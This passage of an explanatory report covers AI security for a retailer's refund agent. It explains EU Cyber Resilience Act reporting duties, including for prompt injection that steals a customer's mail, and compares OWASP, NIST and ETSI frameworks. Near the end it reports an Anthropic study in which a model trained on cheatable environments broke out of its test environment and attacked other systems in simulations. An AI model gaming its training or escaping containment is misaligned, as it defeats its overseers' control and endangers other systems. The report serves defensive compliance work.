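The retailer may choose whether to tell anyone outside the company about the refund email, but a company that sells software in the EU often has no such choice. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers hardware and software products on the EU market, and any remote service that the manufacturer designed and that the product needs in order to work. Most of its requirements apply from December 2027, but the reporting duties in Article 14 apply from 11 September 2026 and also cover products already on sale.

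A manufacturer must report when it learns that an attacker is exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security.

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or safeguard becoming available | Within a month of the fuller notification |

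The reports go through one online platform to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. The final report is due after either a fix or a safeguard becomes available. This suits AI systems, because if only a fix counted, a manufacturer could wait indefinitely for one for prompt injection before having to file the report.

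The Act has no exemption for AI, and Article 12 covers products that are also high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act. If a company sells an email assistant as an app and an attacker uses prompt injection to steal a customer's mail, the company should expect to report it. A service that people use only through a website is generally outside the Act, though other EU rules may apply. The retailer probably has no duty to report Finding 2, because it runs the agent itself and doesn't supply it to anyone. That could change if it built the agent into its shopping app, and it should get legal advice before doing so, because a 24-hour deadline leaves too little time to seek advice later. Finding 3 involves no attacker and would be hard to fit into either column.

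The reporting periods start when the manufacturer becomes aware of a problem. A company that takes 72 days to notice it and then reports it within a day would meet the deadline, so the Act doesn't replace the retailer's own measure of exposure time.

### What the frameworks add, and whether they are ready

Several organisations have published frameworks against which a company can check its programme. They are at very different stages.

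| Framework | Status in early December 2026 | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP AI Maturity Assessment | Published in August 2025 | A self-assessment in eight areas, with three levels in each |
| NIST's control overlays for AI | A concept paper and one outline | Security controls selected for five kinds of AI use |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft of December 2025, with comments under review in mid-November | Priorities for applying NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework to AI |
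| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published European standard, December 2025 | Minimum security requirements from design to retirement |

OWASP adapted its assessment from its Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM), as Tripwire explains, so a team that already uses SAMM will recognise the structure. Cyber Compliance Watch lists the eight areas: responsible AI, governance, data management, privacy, design, implementation, verification and operations. The levels run from improvised practices to continuously improved ones. Verification and operations overlap most with a vulnerability programme. OWASP SAMM's *Navigating the AI Frontier* (2026) says that AI applications are still fundamentally software but bring specialised security problems.

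The number of maturity models is growing. Cycode's *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)* (2026), from a security vendor, includes two from May 2026, by the SANS Institute and the Cloud Security Alliance. OWASP introduced a separate framework for agents in June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026). The retailer needs at most one of them. A maturity level mostly reflects whether a process exists, so a company could reach a good level for verification while its agent was still paying late refunds.

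NIST's overlays would be the most practical help, but they aren't finished. An overlay is a selection from NIST's catalogue of security controls, adjusted for a particular use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists five planned uses, including single agents and groups of agents. The title follows an executive order of September 2026 that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The only outline so far is for predictive AI, which wouldn't help the retailer much with an agent that pays refunds.

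In the Cyber AI Profile (*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), Megas, Cuthill and colleagues propose a priority for AI for each outcome in the Cybersecurity Framework. For many outcomes, such as including suppliers in incident plans, they write only that standard practices apply. They give top priority to identifying and recording new classes of vulnerability, such as inputs that an attacker has designed to fool a model, and to tracking where training data came from. Oddly, their advice to list agents and their permissions is in the column on AI used for cyber defence. In the column on securing AI systems, they write that standard practices apply to the software inventory, so a team reading only that column could miss the field that explained Finding 2.

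The draft may change considerably. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) mentions more than 1,400 comments on it. NIST had planned a fuller public draft for 2026, but in mid-November its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

ETSI, a European standards body, has the most settled document of the four. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) sets baseline requirements for AI models and systems. Cyber Compliance Watch's *ETSI EN 304 223* counts 13 principles in five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. The standard covers threats such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) says the requirements are for everyone in the AI supply chain, so the retailer could ask its model provider which ones the provider meets. A small customer is more likely to get an answer about a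 published standard than about its own questionnaire.

No published study appears to show that any of these frameworks reduces harm. Such a study would compare incidents or losses at organisations that adopted a framework with those at similar organisations that didn't, and most of the frameworks are too new for such a comparison. The Cloud Security Alliance calls version 1.0 of its model a starting point and asks users to report what works.

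Some individual practices have better evidence. Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of the company's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. This supports checking training tasks for flaws, although the company tested its own models and the attacks were simulated. The tests of CaMeL and Progent likewise support particular designs, but they do not provide evidence for a maturity level.

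The retailer can collect some evidence of its own. If it records the money lost to wrong refunds per 1,000 requests for three months before and after each major change, it will at least learn which changes were followed by lower losses. It could also introduce a change in one country's support agent before the others, to have a comparison group.
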